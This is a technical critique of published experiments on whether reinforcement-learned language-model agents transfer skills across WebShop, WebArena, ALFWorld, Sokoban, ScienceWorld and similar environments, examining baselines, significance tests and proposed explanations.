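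An untrained base model would test this, but the chart does not include one. Outside evidence suggests that including one could have changed how the WebArena results are interpreted. Untrained Llama-3.1-8B solved 14 of the same 165 tasks in Wei and colleagues' somewhat different set-up, while the same model solved only 9 after SFT in Chen and colleagues' experiments. If the untrained model would also have beaten SFT in DreamGym's set-up, a policy could beat SFT in WebArena without having learned anything useful in WebShop.

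Of the two web results, the WebShop one is harder to dismiss in this way and is better evidence of real transfer. Untrained Llama-3.1-8B almost never succeeded in WebShop in other tests, while SFT brought it to 35.1% in DreamGym's set-up. A policy that beat SFT there after practising only on WebArena tasks would probably have gained a lot from that practice. A baseline is still necessary, because DreamGym's WebShop prompt lists the allowed actions, which may also help an untrained model.

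### How hard SFT is to beat

SFT was a weak baseline in WebArena, and it is not clear why. Chen and colleagues list 20,000 recorded steps for it but do not say where the steps came from or how many belonged to successful attempts. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025), which shares some authors with the DreamGym paper, used trajectories from the same four leaderboard agents as DreamGym's simulator. It kept 554 trajectories, with 7,044 steps, after removing failed attempts. If DreamGym's SFT data came from a similar source, much of it may have come from failed attempts, which would have trained the model to imitate mistakes.

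Better training data existed for WebArena-Lite. *VisualAgentBench* provides 1,186 training samples, generated from about 40 task prototypes with programs that solve them. Wei and colleagues used SFT on a larger public collection to train a model that solved 34 tasks, ten more than the best DreamGym agent trained only on synthetic experience for WebArena itself. A policy trained on WebShop would be very unlikely to beat that baseline.

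The comparison also distorts the overall pattern of results because SFT is a much stronger baseline in ALFWorld. The last column of the following table shows the score of a hypothetical transferred policy that keeps 60% of the success rate of a policy trained for the target. The other numbers are for Llama-3.2-3B, with GRPO as the RL algorithm.

| Target | SFT | DreamGym policy trained for the target | Imaginary transferred policy |
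|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 32.0% | 59.3% | 35.6% |
| WebArena-Lite | 6.1% | 13.3% | 8.0% |
| ALFWorld | 61.7% | 62.1% | 37.3% |

This policy loses the same proportion of its performance in every environment, yet it beats SFT in both web environments and falls far short of it in ALFWorld. With the other two models and GRPO, SFT beat even the DreamGym policy trained for ALFWorld, so a transferred policy would have had to outperform that policy to beat SFT there.

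The actual scores in ALFWorld may well be much lower than 37%. But a comparison with SFT cannot show that skills transfer between websites but not to household tasks, because the SFT score is so much higher in ALFWorld. A fairer comparison would subtract the untrained model's score from both the transferred policy's score and the score of the policy trained for the target, then divide the first result by the second.

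### Twenty-two successes against ten

WebArena-Lite has only 165 tasks, so chance could explain a small lead. Most of the 24 WebArena-Lite scores in the main results seem to come from a single test run each, since 22 of them correspond to whole numbers of tasks. The other two, 10.0% and 11.2%, correspond to 16.5 and 18.5 tasks, which could be averages of two runs.

The main results also give a rough ceiling for the transferred policy, which would probably do no better in WebArena than a policy trained for it. With GRPO, Llama-3.2-3B solved 22 tasks after DreamGym practice for WebArena and 10 after SFT. Llama-3.1-8B solved 15 and 9. If the two success rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$ and each comes from $n$ tasks, the standard error of the difference is

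$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

Counts of 22 and 10 give rates of 0.133 and 0.061, a lead of 7.3 percentage points with a standard error of 3.2 points. The 95% confidence interval, 1.96 standard errors either way, runs from 0.9 to 13.6 points, so the true advantage could be tiny or very large.

The table adds p-values. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two policies were equally good. Fisher's exact test treats the two sets of results as independent.

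| Successes out of 165 | Lead | 95% interval | p, independent results | p, same tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 against 10 | 7.3 points | 0.9 to 13.6 | 0.04 | 0.0005 to 0.05 |
| 15 against 9 | 3.6 points | −2.0 to 9.2 | 0.29 | 0.03 to 0.31 |

A policy needs at least 22 successes in WebArena for its lead over SFT's 10 to be significant at the 5% level in Fisher's test; 21 gives a p-value of 0.058. To reach that level, a policy trained for WebShop would have to do as well in WebArena as the policy trained for WebArena. For Llama-3.1-8B, even the policy trained for WebArena doesn't have a clear lead over SFT.

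However, both models attempted the same tasks, which can make the evidence stronger. Only tasks that one model solved and the other failed can distinguish them. If DreamGym's 22 successes include all 10 of the SFT model's, there are 12 such tasks and DreamGym solved all of them. The p-value is then the chance of 12 coin tosses all landing the same way ($2 \times 0.5^{12} \approx 0.0005$). If the models have no successes in common, DreamGym solved 22 of 32 such tasks, and the p-value is 0.05. The last column of the table gives this range. A list of which tasks each model solved would narrow it to a single value without further experiments.

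These calculations account only for uncertainty from the choice of test tasks. Scores could also change if the same model were trained again with a different random seed, or if WebArena's checking programs made errors. DreamGym's lead in the environment used for training appears with three models and two algorithms, so it is more certain than any one pair of scores suggests, but the transfer chart shows only one policy for each direction.

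Chen and colleagues do not state the number of WebShop test tasks. If there were 500, a method would need to beat SFT's 32% by about six points to pass the same threshold.

### Simpler explanations for the web results

Even if the leads are real and an untrained model would have scored lower, the policies could have learned something much narrower than general habits of behaviour.

The transferred policies might have learned to read a particular format. If both web environments present pages as short lists of elements, practice in one teaches the policy to use them in the other. In WebArena, a policy could also score higher just because it had got better at following the converter's hints about what to do next. To test this, one could give the transferred policy and the untrained model the full accessibility tree, without the hints. If the transferred policy's lead disappeared, its skill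 would depend on the converted pages.

*CAST* (2026) trains agents on three games and then tests them zero-shot on ALFWorld and WebShop. All the environments use the same loop, with one action per turn, and only the observations and available commands change. Failures are easier to interpret because an unfamiliar loop can't be the cause, but successes remain ambiguous because the agent may have learned mainly how to operate the loop. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026), subtitled "Semantics or Interfaces?", addresses a similar problem for agents trained on demonstrations, and its environments include WebShop and ALFWorld.

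The transfer between the two web environments may also come from shared habits of searching and clicking. Both environments reward an agent for typing a sensible query, opening a promising result and checking the details. These habits are reusable but specific to the web. WebArena even includes a shop, so a WebShop policy could have gained all its extra successes there. Separate scores for each site would show whether it also improved on GitLab and the discussion forum. Another test would be to disable the search boxes, or pick tasks that require changing a setting instead of finding an item, and see whether the lead remained.

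RL may also have helped mainly by reducing basic errors. A small model often fails because it writes an invalid command, repeats itself or stops too early, and practice in almost any environment could make these errors less frequent. The obvious control is a policy trained for ALFWorld and tested in WebArena. If it also beat SFT, web skills could not explain the result. Chen and colleagues had already trained ALFWorld policies for their main results, but the chart shows only policies trained on WebShop and WebArena. Counting invalid commands before and after training would be another simple check.

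None of these controls would show whether synthetic experience caused the transfer. That would require training a policy with ordinary RL in the real WebShop and testing it in WebArena. Chen and colleagues attribute the transfer to DreamGym's abstract space, but the ordinary policy may transfer just as well. The two kinds of training gave similar results in WebShop itself. Testing an SFT model trained on WebShop demonstrations would show whether practice transfers better than imitation. Chen and colleagues had already trained both models, so each comparison would have required only running the test tasks again and converting the pages where the formats differed.

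### The drop in ALFWorld

Chen and colleagues interpret the performance drop in ALFWorld as a sign of "the limits of current meta-representations". This explanation would make sense if skills transferred between environments through the shared format. ALFWorld has rooms and objects instead of numbered page elements, and web shopping involves nothing like heating a potato before putting it down.

The prompts complicate this explanation, because WebShop's is nearly identical to ALFWorld's but differs much more from WebArena's. The WebShop and ALFWorld prompts both contain the task, the number of steps taken, the recent observations and actions, the current observation, a list of admissible actions, and an instruction to reason step by step and then choose one action from the list. WebArena's prompt has a different layout, with a long description of possible commands and no list of currently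 admissible actions.

If a familiar prompt were enough, the WebShop policy should have transferred more easily to ALFWorld than to WebArena, but it apparently did not. This is evidence against the narrowest explanation, that the policy had learned only to handle a prompt format. The results fit better with the policy having learned how websites work. That knowledge would extend beyond the patterns of one shop, but it would hardly be "domain-agnostic", since it would apply only to the web.

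It is also unclear whether web practice helped, hurt or made no difference in ALFWorld. *CS224R Final Report*, a Stanford student project by Liu and Sjoqvist, reports that untrained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct succeeded on 1.3% of ALFWorld tasks. If the model in the DreamGym chart started equally low, a transferred score of 15% would be a substantial gain, though still far below SFT. If it started at 25%, the same 15% would be negative transfer, but the bars in the chart would look identical.

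Liu and Sjoqvist measured their baseline, then trained the model in BabyAI, a grid world in which agents follow simple instructions, and tested its transfer to ALFWorld. They varied how much a list of valid actions helped the agent at each step, to find out whether relying on the list causes transfer to fail. DreamGym's WebShop policy also trained with such a list but had none in WebArena. Retraining it without the list in its prompt would show whether the list had limited its transfer there.

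## Training on one of four environments: losses elsewhere and ways to reduce them

DreamGym's transfer test did not show whether training on web tasks helps or harms an agent in a household game. Liu and colleagues measured this by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with RL in one environment at a time and comparing its scores in the others before and after. After RL in WebShop, one version of the model completed 10.8% of tasks in ALFWorld, the household game, down from 25.8%. RL in ALFWorld cut the same version's WebShop score from 34.4% to 15.2%. DreamGym's policies, by contrast, transferred between two web environments well enough to beat SFT.

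The four environments are WebShop, ALFWorld, the puzzle game Sokoban and the virtual laboratory ScienceWorld. All four are coded simulators, in which a program with fixed rules determines the result of each action. They don't use a model to predict the next observation, so invented facts or inconsistent pages can't explain the losses.

### A box puzzle and a virtual laboratory

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares but cannot pull them, so one wrong push into a corner can make a puzzle unsolvable. Liu and colleagues use a version with a single box on a 6 × 6 grid. The agent reads the board as a list of coordinates, such as `Wall at (0, 0)`, which give the row and column counted from the top left.

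In the sample observation, the player is at (4, 3), the box is directly above at (3, 3), and the target is at (2, 1). Five moves solve the puzzle. Moving up pushes the box to (2, 3), moving right and then up brings the player to the right of the box, and moving left twice pushes the box onto the target. The agent had already used 27 moves without solving it, and its next move was to the right, into a wall.

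ScienceWorld is much larger. It is a text-based world of ten connected locations, written in about 40,000 lines of code (Wang, Jansen and colleagues, 2022). The program calculates how heat passes between objects, whether an electrical circuit is complete and how plants grow. Its 30 tasks come from primary-school science. In one, the agent has to find out whether a metal fork conducts electricity. It must fetch the fork from the kitchen, wire it into a circuit with a battery and a light bulb in the workshop, and put it in the blue box if the bulb lights up.

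At each step in ScienceWorld, the agent can combine 25 types of action with the objects around it in about 200,000 ways, few of which make sense. The environment normally gives partial credit for intermediate steps, but Liu and colleagues rewarded only complete success.

### Two starting checkpoints

Liu and colleagues started Llama's main training from two checkpoints, or saved versions of the model, that their preliminary training had produced. The text below uses descriptive names for these checkpoints instead of the original labels, V1 and V2.

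Twenty steps of RL in WebShop raised the RL checkpoint's success rate there to 34.4%, but it still almost never succeeded in ScienceWorld. The SFT checkpoint had 100 steps of supervised fine-tuning. About 83% of the training examples were expert demonstrations from ScienceWorld, 13% came from ALFWorld and 4% from WebShop. The RL checkpoint had generated the ALFWorld and WebShop examples, which included both failures and successes.

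From these checkpoints, they ran GRPO for 150 steps in a single environment. Each step used eight attempts at each of 16 tasks, for a total of 19,200 attempts per run. They repeated every run with three random seeds and averaged the scores over the last four saved versions of each policy, from steps 105 to 150.

### What the training cost elsewhere

The table gives success rates in per cent. Bold type marks the environment in which the policy trained.

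| Policy | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL checkpoint | 25.8 | 34.4 | 12.5 | 3.1 |
| + RL in ALFWorld | **73.0** | 15.2 | 14.0 | – |
| + RL in WebShop | 10.8 | **58.0** | 12.8 | – |
| + RL in Sokoban | 20.5 | 15.0 | **48.5** | – |
| SFT checkpoint | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| + RL in ALFWorld | **82.5** | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| + RL in WebShop | 17.0 | **67.0** | 9.0 | 13.8 |
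| + RL in Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | **49.8** | 13.0 |
| + RL in ScienceWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | **38.2** |

Every policy improved greatly in its training environment. Of the 18 scores in other environments, 16 are lower than before training, and the other two, both in Sokoban, rose by 1.5 and 0.3 points.

Some of the smaller losses could be noise. All eight starting scores correspond to whole numbers of successes out of 128, so each probably comes from a single run over 128 tasks. If so, most of them have a standard error of 3 to 4 points. The drop in ALFWorld from 25.8% to 10.8% is far too large to be due to chance, but the drops of about 2 points after ScienceWorld training might be.

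The fall in WebShop performance from 34.4% to 15.2% is partly forgetting, because ALFWorld training undid some of the RL checkpoint's recent progress in shopping. After the fall, the policy was still much better at shopping than the original Llama model. The fall in ALFWorld performance after WebShop training is clearer evidence of negative transfer, because the RL checkpoint had never trained in ALFWorld and so had no recent gains there to lose.

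Unfamiliar commands are unlikely to be the cause either. In all four environments, the prompt specifies the currently allowed actions and the same response format, which is written reasoning followed by one action. A policy trained only in WebShop still receives `go to cabinet 1` and the other valid commands in full in ALFWorld. ScienceWorld is a little harder because its prompt lists patterns such as `connect OBJ to OBJ`, and the agent has to fill in the objects.

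Other experiments found smaller losses or none. In *CAST*, ordinary GRPO on Sokoban barely changed the scores of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, which went from 30.2% to 31.5% in ALFWorld and from 18.8% to 20.4% in WebShop. The model had not been trained specifically for WebShop, so it had no such training to lose. The choice of game also mattered, since GRPO on Minesweeper lowered the same model's scores to 22.3% in ALFWorld and 14.0% in WebShop. Xi and colleagues trained in five environments and saw gains elsewhere in most cases and losses in some. The effect of RL in one environment on performance in others depends partly on what the model could already do.

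### State richness and planning complexity

To find which training environments do the least harm, Liu and colleagues ranked the policies from best to worst in each test environment, treating differences of less than half a point as ties. They added up the ranks for each training environment, so a lower total is better. ScienceWorld's total of 3 means that the policy trained on it came first or joint first in all three other environments.

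They explain the ranking with two properties. State information richness is the amount of information the agent must process at each step, measured as the average number of characters in a state. Planning complexity is the difficulty of putting together a long sequence of actions, measured as the average number of steps in an attempt, with every failed attempt counted as 50 steps. Both averages come from 128 attempts per environment by the SFT checkpoint.

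| Trained in | Characters per state | Steps per attempt | Rank total, SFT checkpoint | Rank total, both checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 3 | – |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 5 | 7 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 6 | 10 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | 8 | 10 |

ScienceWorld and Sokoban have both long states and long attempts, while WebShop and ALFWorld each have only one of the two. The first two make an agent search a crowded observation and think several steps ahead, which is plausibly useful practice for almost any other environment.

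The measurements give the idea only weak support. A full list of Sokoban coordinates takes up about 400 characters, and the sample prompt contains two of them, one for the previous step and one for the current step. The average of 3,114 characters must therefore include the rules of the game and other instructions, which are the same at every step. The average also depends on how the board is written. *lmgame-Bench* (2025), a collection of game tests for language models, draws a 6 × 6 board with 36 symbols, one per square. The same puzzle would look far less rich in that format. Liu and colleagues chose coordinates for the unrelated reason that Llama made no real progress with a grid of symbols.

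The measure of planning complexity mostly reflects how often the model fails. It ranks the four environments in exactly the reverse order of the SFT checkpoint's success rates. An agent that solved 14% of puzzles in eight moves each and failed the rest would average 44 steps, which matches Sokoban's figure, although none of its successful plans was long. The sample puzzle above needs five moves. During training, Sokoban attempts ended after 15 moves, compared with 50 in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, so training on Sokoban could not have rewarded very long plans.

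Four environments are also too few to establish which properties of an environment make training on it transfer. They can be ordered in only 24 ways, so an irrelevant property has a one-in-twelve chance of matching the ranking exactly or in reverse. Liu and colleagues picked their two properties after seeing the results, and neither reproduces the ranking by itself. The ranking also isn't very stable. With the RL checkpoint alone, ALFWorld ties with Sokoban for the best total and WebShop comes last. Liu and colleagues themselves call their evidence "indicative rather than conclusive".

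### Realism and similarity

After 150 steps of training from the SFT checkpoint, the ALFWorld policy scored 10.0% in ScienceWorld, lower than the Sokoban policy (13.0%) and the WebShop policy (13.8%). ALFWorld and ScienceWorld both have rooms, containers and objects to pick up, described in short English sentences, while Sokoban is an abstract grid. Liu and colleagues conclude that realism and similar text are not the main factors in generalisation.

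The SFT checkpoint had started at 18.0%, so all three policies got worse. The paper's abstract describes this result as "stronger generalization" from Sokoban, but Sokoban training only did less damage than ALFWorld training and did not visibly help the agent with the laboratory tasks.

A policy might lose less performance elsewhere because it has learned less. Sokoban training added 35.7 points in Sokoban, whereas ALFWorld training added 60.6 in ALFWorld. Liu and colleagues therefore continued the Sokoban training to 300 steps, which raised the gain there to 68.4 points. The policy still scored 36.9% in WebShop, compared with 30.5% after ALFWorld training, so the amount learned can't be the whole explanation. In ScienceWorld, however, its score dropped to 9.7%, about the same as the ALFWorld policy's. The headline comparison between Sokoban and ALFWorld therefore holds only for the shorter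 training run.

The results are still evidence that practice in a similar-looking environment isn't the safest choice. Similarity might even do harm. ALFWorld's prompt lists complete commands, and a policy that has learned to copy one of them may do badly in ScienceWorld, where it has to build commands from patterns. Counting invalid commands would test this guess. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026) attributes its agents' transfer partly to realistic workplace tasks, but those tasks were also varied and came with detailed grading, so realism may not have helped.

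### Adding irrelevant text to observations

Because the link between state richness and transfer is only a correlation, Liu and colleagues also changed richness directly by adding irrelevant text to the observations during training. They kept the goals, actions and rewards the same. In ALFWorld, the added sentences mention objects unrelated to the task, such as a greasy mug or a dusty vase. In WebShop, they are advertisements and trivial product details, such as washing instructions. In Sokoban, they describe things outside the walls that the player cannot reach, such as a leaking pipe.

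Each entry in the next table shows the success rate after training without the added text, then with it. The last column gives the relative change in each row's total score.

| Checkpoint and training | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | ScienceWorld | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL, ALFWorld | – | 15.2 → 23.8 | 14.0 → 11.2 | – | +20% |
| RL, WebShop | 10.8 → 17.8 | – | 12.8 → 11.0 | – | +22% |
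| RL, Sokoban | 20.5 → 21.2 | 15.0 → 24.8 | – | – | +30% |
| SFT, ALFWorld | – | 30.5 → 30.3 | 9.8 → 11.0 | 10.0 → 12.5 | +7% |
| SFT, WebShop | 17.0 → 25.8 | – | 9.0 → 11.8 | 13.8 → 15.5 | +33% |
| SFT, Sokoban | 20.0 → 20.8 | 34.0 → 37.0 | – | 13.0 → 13.0 | +6% |

For the RL checkpoint, the paper reports larger changes of 32.6%, 35.5% and 42.5%, but these do not follow from its own formula, which is used here. Some of its other percentages show losses of more than 100%, which is impossible for a success rate, so the raw scores are more reliable throughout.

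Eleven of the 15 scores went up, one stayed the same and three went down. On average, the 15 scores rose by 2.8 points. In the training environment, the largest loss was 4 points, and several policies improved slightly. The method is therefore a precaution with little downside for anyone who doesn't know where an agent will be used.

Two of the three declines were in Sokoban. When policies from the RL checkpoint were trained in ALFWorld or WebShop, their Sokoban scores held steady with ordinary training but fell to 11.2% and 11.0% with the added text, slightly below the starting score of 12.5%. Differences this small may be due to chance. Even so, Liu and colleagues' statement that the method helped "universally" with this checkpoint is true only of the totals.

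The added text mostly reduces losses without producing gains. Only one of the 15 scores ends up above its starting point. That score, on ALFWorld, rises from 21.9% to 25.8% after WebShop training from the SFT checkpoint.

The amounts of text added cast doubt on Liu and colleagues' view that these results are causal evidence that richer states improve transfer. For the RL checkpoint, they added about 25 sentences to each ALFWorld observation, nearly doubling the average state's length. They added only one advertisement and one product detail to a WebShop product page, a tiny amount for a state of some 3,000 characters. If the benefit depended on the volume of information, ALFWorld training should have gained far more. But the gains were about the same for both environments with the RL checkpoint, and much larger for WebShop training with the SFT checkpoint.

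Another possibility is that the variation helps, because random text makes it harder for a policy to rely on the exact wording of an observation. Liu and colleagues mention this effect, but their experiment changes the length and variability of the text together. Adding the same irrelevant paragraph to every observation would change only the length. If transfer improved only with random text, the cause would be variability rather than "richness".

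DreamGym does the opposite by using an abstract text state, so an agent trained on it may struggle with cluttered pages because it has never had to ignore irrelevant details.

### Switching off written reasoning

In the experiments so far, the agent wrote out its reasoning before every action. Liu and colleagues also trained and tested policies that acted without writing out any reasoning. These policies succeeded at least as often in the training environment, but sometimes did far worse in other environments. After ALFWorld training from the SFT checkpoint, the policy scored 30.5% in WebShop with written reasoning and 1.0% without it.

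One explanation is that reasoning gives the policy a routine that works in any environment. In the published samples from ALFWorld, WebShop and Sokoban, the agent describes "the current situation", restates its goal, then picks an action. A policy that doesn't reason learns to map observations directly to commands, and learning to output `open fridge` in a kitchen doesn't help it in WebShop.

This works even when the reasoning is poor, as it often is in the samples. The Sokoban agent correctly notes that it can push the box upwards, then decides to go right. In a ScienceWorld sample, the agent has to test whether an unknown substance conducts electricity. It reasons that the substance is already in the blue box, although the observation shows that the box is empty, then flips a switch that isn't connected to anything.

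*lmgame-Bench* reports WebShop scores for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that was trained on a small version of Sokoban and had no prior WebShop training. The scores cover every combination of training with or without reasoning and testing with or without it.

| Training on Sokoban | WebShop, tested with reasoning | WebShop, tested without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0% | 37.9% |
| With reasoning | 19.1% | 41.8% |
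| Without reasoning | 10.5% | 43.8% |

The collapse does not appear here. The policy that trained and acted without reasoning has the highest score in the table. Written reasoning made the untrained model much worse at shopping, perhaps because the prompt demanded a strict format and a very short answer.

This also changes how to interpret the rise from 7.0% to 19.1%, which *lmgame-Bench* presents as a benefit of game training for real-world decisions. With 256 test tasks, the gain is too large to be chance. But the untrained model could do twice as well as the trained one by skipping the reasoning. Sokoban practice may have taught the model to reason and act in the required format more than it taught skills useful for shopping. Without reasoning in either training or testing, the gain was 5.9 points, with a standard error of about 4.

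Written reasoning can therefore protect transfer, as it did for Llama after ALFWorld training, but its effect depends on the model and the prompt. A transfer score measured with reasoning needs a baseline also measured with reasoning, because otherwise a change in format can look like a change in skill.

### What SFT warm-up protects

The SFT checkpoint generally lost less performance than the RL checkpoint in environments that its fine-tuning data covered, but it lost more in Sokoban, which the data did not include.

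| Trained in → tested in | In the SFT data? | RL checkpoint | SFT checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban → WebShop | Yes | 34.4 → 15.0 (−56%) | 38.3 → 34.0 (−11%) |
| ALFWorld → WebShop | Yes | 34.4 → 15.2 (−56%) | 38.3 → 30.5 (−20%) |
| WebShop → ALFWorld | Yes | 25.8 → 10.8 (−58%) | 21.9 → 17.0 (−22%) |
| Sokoban → ALFWorld | Yes | 25.8 → 20.5 (−21%) | 21.9 → 20.0 (−9%) |
| ALFWorld → Sokoban | No | 12.5 → 14.0 (+12%) | 14.1 → 9.8 (−30%) |
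| WebShop → Sokoban | No | 12.5 → 12.8 (+2%) | 14.1 → 9.0 (−36%) |

For the move from ALFWorld to WebShop, the paper's own comparison gives final scores of 10.8% and 17.8%, which imply larger losses than the figures used here. Those scores are probably a copying error, because the paper also gives them as the ALFWorld scores of WebShop-trained policies without and with added text. The paper's ranking supports the figures used here, because it treats the ALFWorld and Sokoban policies from the RL checkpoint as tied in WebShop, where the Sokoban policy scored 15.0%.

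SFT protected performance in WebShop even though WebShop supplied only 4% of the SFT examples, and many of those were presumably failures. Liu and colleagues suggest that seeing how an environment responds is enough to consolidate what a model knows about it. Policies started from the SFT checkpoint also gained more during RL in ALFWorld and WebShop than those started from the RL checkpoint, and about as much in Sokoban, so their smaller losses did not come from learning less.

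The benefit in ALFWorld is less clear. After Sokoban training, the two policies scored almost the same there, 20.5% and 20.0%. The SFT checkpoint lost less mainly because it started almost 4 points lower.

The only evidence that warm-up makes agents more likely to forget other skills comes from Sokoban. It was the only environment that Liu and colleagues' warm-up examples didn't cover, so they could not tell whether the effect came from leaving an environment out or from something peculiar to a spatial puzzle. Repeating the experiment without the WebShop examples would help, because WebShop would then also be uncovered, and its score is high enough to show a clear loss.

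ScienceWorld does not fit the pattern. It supplied 83% of the SFT data, yet the SFT checkpoint's score there fell by 44% after ALFWorld training, 28% after Sokoban training and 23% after WebShop training. These losses are similar to those in Sokoban, which the data did not cover. One difference is that the ScienceWorld examples were expert demonstrations, while those from ALFWorld and WebShop were the model's own attempts. Fine-tuning a model on its own attempts may reinforce what it can already do, whereas later training may more easily overwrite behaviour copied from an expert.

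## Training on one of five environments, and two smaller tests of distant transfer

Xi and colleagues ran much the same experiment as Liu and colleagues, but with five environments and different models, and mostly found small gains rather than losses in the environments left out of training. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO in one environment at a time. On average, the 3B model improved by 51 points in its training environment and 3.3 points in the other four, while the 7B model improved by 41 and 3.4 points.

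### SearchQA, TextCraft and BabyAI

Besides WebShop and ALFWorld, the study used a search environment and two games. In SearchQA, the agent answers factual questions using a search engine. It has two commands, `search` and `answer`, and its answer must match the reference exactly, so a correct answer in different words fails. The 400 test questions probably come from the training framework that Xi and colleagues used, whose paper, *AgentGym-RL* (2025), reports results on 400 questions from seven collections. The name SearchQA doesn't always refer to the same mix of collections. For example, *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) uses only two of the seven for training.

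TextCraft is based on crafting in the video game Minecraft. The agent has to make an item by following recipes, sometimes in a chain of up to four. In a sample task from *AgentGym* (2024), the collection that supplied the tasks, the goal is a gold nugget and the prompt lists eight recipes, only one of them relevant. The agent has to get a gold ingot and then issue `craft 9 gold nugget using 1 gold ingot`. Longer chains are much harder. In *AgentGym-RL*'s tests, untrained Qwen2.5-7B completed 81% of one-recipe tasks, 41% of two-recipe tasks and no three-recipe tasks.

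BabyAI's grid world contains coloured balls, boxes, keys and doors, and a typical instruction is "go to the red ball". The agent receives a text description of the grid, for example that a grey box is one step ahead and one step to the left. The agent can turn and step forward, or use a shortcut such as `go to red ball 1`. After every action, BabyAI gives the agent a list of the actions now available. It is the only one of the five environments that Xi and colleagues classify as providing such a list.

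They averaged the results of eight attempts at each test task, with up to 20 turns per attempt. They do not mention repeating the training with other random seeds, so the results in each row below probably come from a single trained policy.

### Where the gains were

Bold type marks the environment in which the policy trained. The last column gives the average change in the other four.

| Model and training | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI | Elsewhere |
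|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, untrained | 15.3 | 23.7 | 14.5 | 13.2 | 61.8 | – |
| + WebShop | **87.9** | 25.8 | 18.5 | 23.1 | 70.9 | +6.3 |
| + SearchQA | 23.0 | **41.8** | 22.8 | 12.1 | 65.7 | +4.7 |
| + TextCraft | 14.5 | 22.2 | **73.9** | 11.0 | 63.7 | −0.7 |
| + ALFWorld | 21.9 | 23.5 | 24.9 | **91.8** | 64.7 | +4.9 |
| + BabyAI | 28.4 | 22.6 | 16.8 | 4.5 | **86.6** | +1.4 |
| 7B, untrained | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 | – |
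| + WebShop | **86.5** | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 | +4.7 |
| + SearchQA | 47.1 | **46.1** | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 | +5.9 |
| + TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | **80.9** | 31.5 | 78.0 | +6.7 |
| + ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | **92.0** | 72.9 | +3.1 |
| + BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | **88.8** | −3.2 |

Of the 40 scores in other environments, 28 rose and 12 fell, with an average gain of 3 points. The change depended more on the target environment than on the training environment. BabyAI and TextCraft scores rose for both models after training in any other environment, by averages of 7.5 and 5.2 points. WebShop scores rose in six of eight cases, by 5.3 points on average. SearchQA and ALFWorld scores each rose in only three of eight cases, with average changes of −0.1 and −1.0 points.

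Part of the benefit may come from how the environments award points. The published WebShop scores seem to include partial credit, since 28.59% of 1,600 attempts is not a whole number of successes. In BabyAI, the reward shrinks with every step the agent takes, so some of the gain there may come from finishing tasks in fewer steps rather than from completing more of them.

A fairer measure of transfer divides the gain from training in another environment by the gain from training in the target itself. In BabyAI, the 7B model achieved 50 to 61% of the direct gain after training in WebShop, SearchQA or TextCraft. The best results for the other targets were much lower, such as 32% in WebShop and 13% in ALFWorld. BabyAI's tasks are short and its commands are spelled out, so an agent may need little more than the habit of choosing sensible actions and stopping when it is done.

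### From answering questions to shopping

The largest gain in the table is from SearchQA to WebShop, where the 7B model's score rose from 28.6 to 47.1. The 3B model gained 7.7 points. Xi and colleagues explain that an agent trained on SearchQA learns to write better queries and pick out the important details in long results. In their example, the untrained model pastes the whole shopping request into the search box, gets many irrelevant products and chooses one from the wrong category. After SearchQA training, the model searches for the key details and buys the right item.

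This explanation is plausible but rests mainly on one example. One could separate the two skills by giving both models the same list of search results. If the trained model still chose better products, it would have learned to read results as well as to write queries.

Transfer in the opposite direction was much weaker. Training on WebShop raised SearchQA scores by only 2.2 points for the 3B model and 2.1 for the 7B model, possibly because the two environments require different kinds of searching. A shopping request already contains most of the words the agent needs, whereas a factual question may require the agent to find one fact before it can look up another. In another published example, an agent trained in SearchQA makes its query more specific after a failed search, while an agent trained in ALFWorld repeats nearly the same search until it fails the task. Training on WebShop may not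 teach an agent to revise its searches this way either, although Xi and colleagues show no example of a WebShop-trained agent in SearchQA.

The researchers also had GPT-5-mini sort failed attempts into eight types. One type, "state or memory inconsistency", covers agents that forget what they have found or needlessly repeat a step. In WebShop, it accounted for 4.3% of failures by agents trained there and 21.9% of failures by agents trained elsewhere. The gap in the number of such failures is even larger, because agents trained elsewhere failed more often. If we treat the 7B model's scores as rough success rates, 1,000 attempts would include about 6 such failures after WebShop training and about 150 after training elsewhere.

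The published comparison has no untrained model, so these figures do not show that training elsewhere damaged the agents' memory. An untrained model may have made these mistakes just as often, in which case training on WebShop removed an existing weakness and training elsewhere left it in place. Another common problem, guessing or inventing an answer, barely changed in SearchQA, where it made up 23.8% of failures after training there and 21.2% after training elsewhere. "Confirmation bias", where an agent becomes sure of an answer and stops checking, exceeded 10% in every setting. One model assigned all these labels, and Xi and colleagues do not report checking them against human judgements.

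### From shopping to household chores

WebShop training raised the 3B model's ALFWorld score from 13.2 to 23.1 but lowered the 7B model's from 26.6 to 24.1. The 3B model's gain is probably too large to be due to the choice of test tasks. Even if all eight attempts at each of the 200 tasks always had the same result, leaving only 200 independent observations, the standard error of the gain would be 3.8 points. On the same assumption, the standard error of the 7B model's loss is 4.3 points, so the loss may be due to chance.

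After training, the two models scored almost the same. Training on WebShop may have given the 3B model some basic skills in acting step by step that the 7B model already had. The results on the other targets don't support this explanation, though, because WebShop training helped the 7B model more in both TextCraft and BabyAI.

DreamGym's transfer chart doesn't include an untrained model, so it could hide a benefit like the one in the 3B result. That model's score of 23.1% is ten points higher than without training, but far below the 61.7% that a different 3B model reached with SFT in DreamGym's tests.

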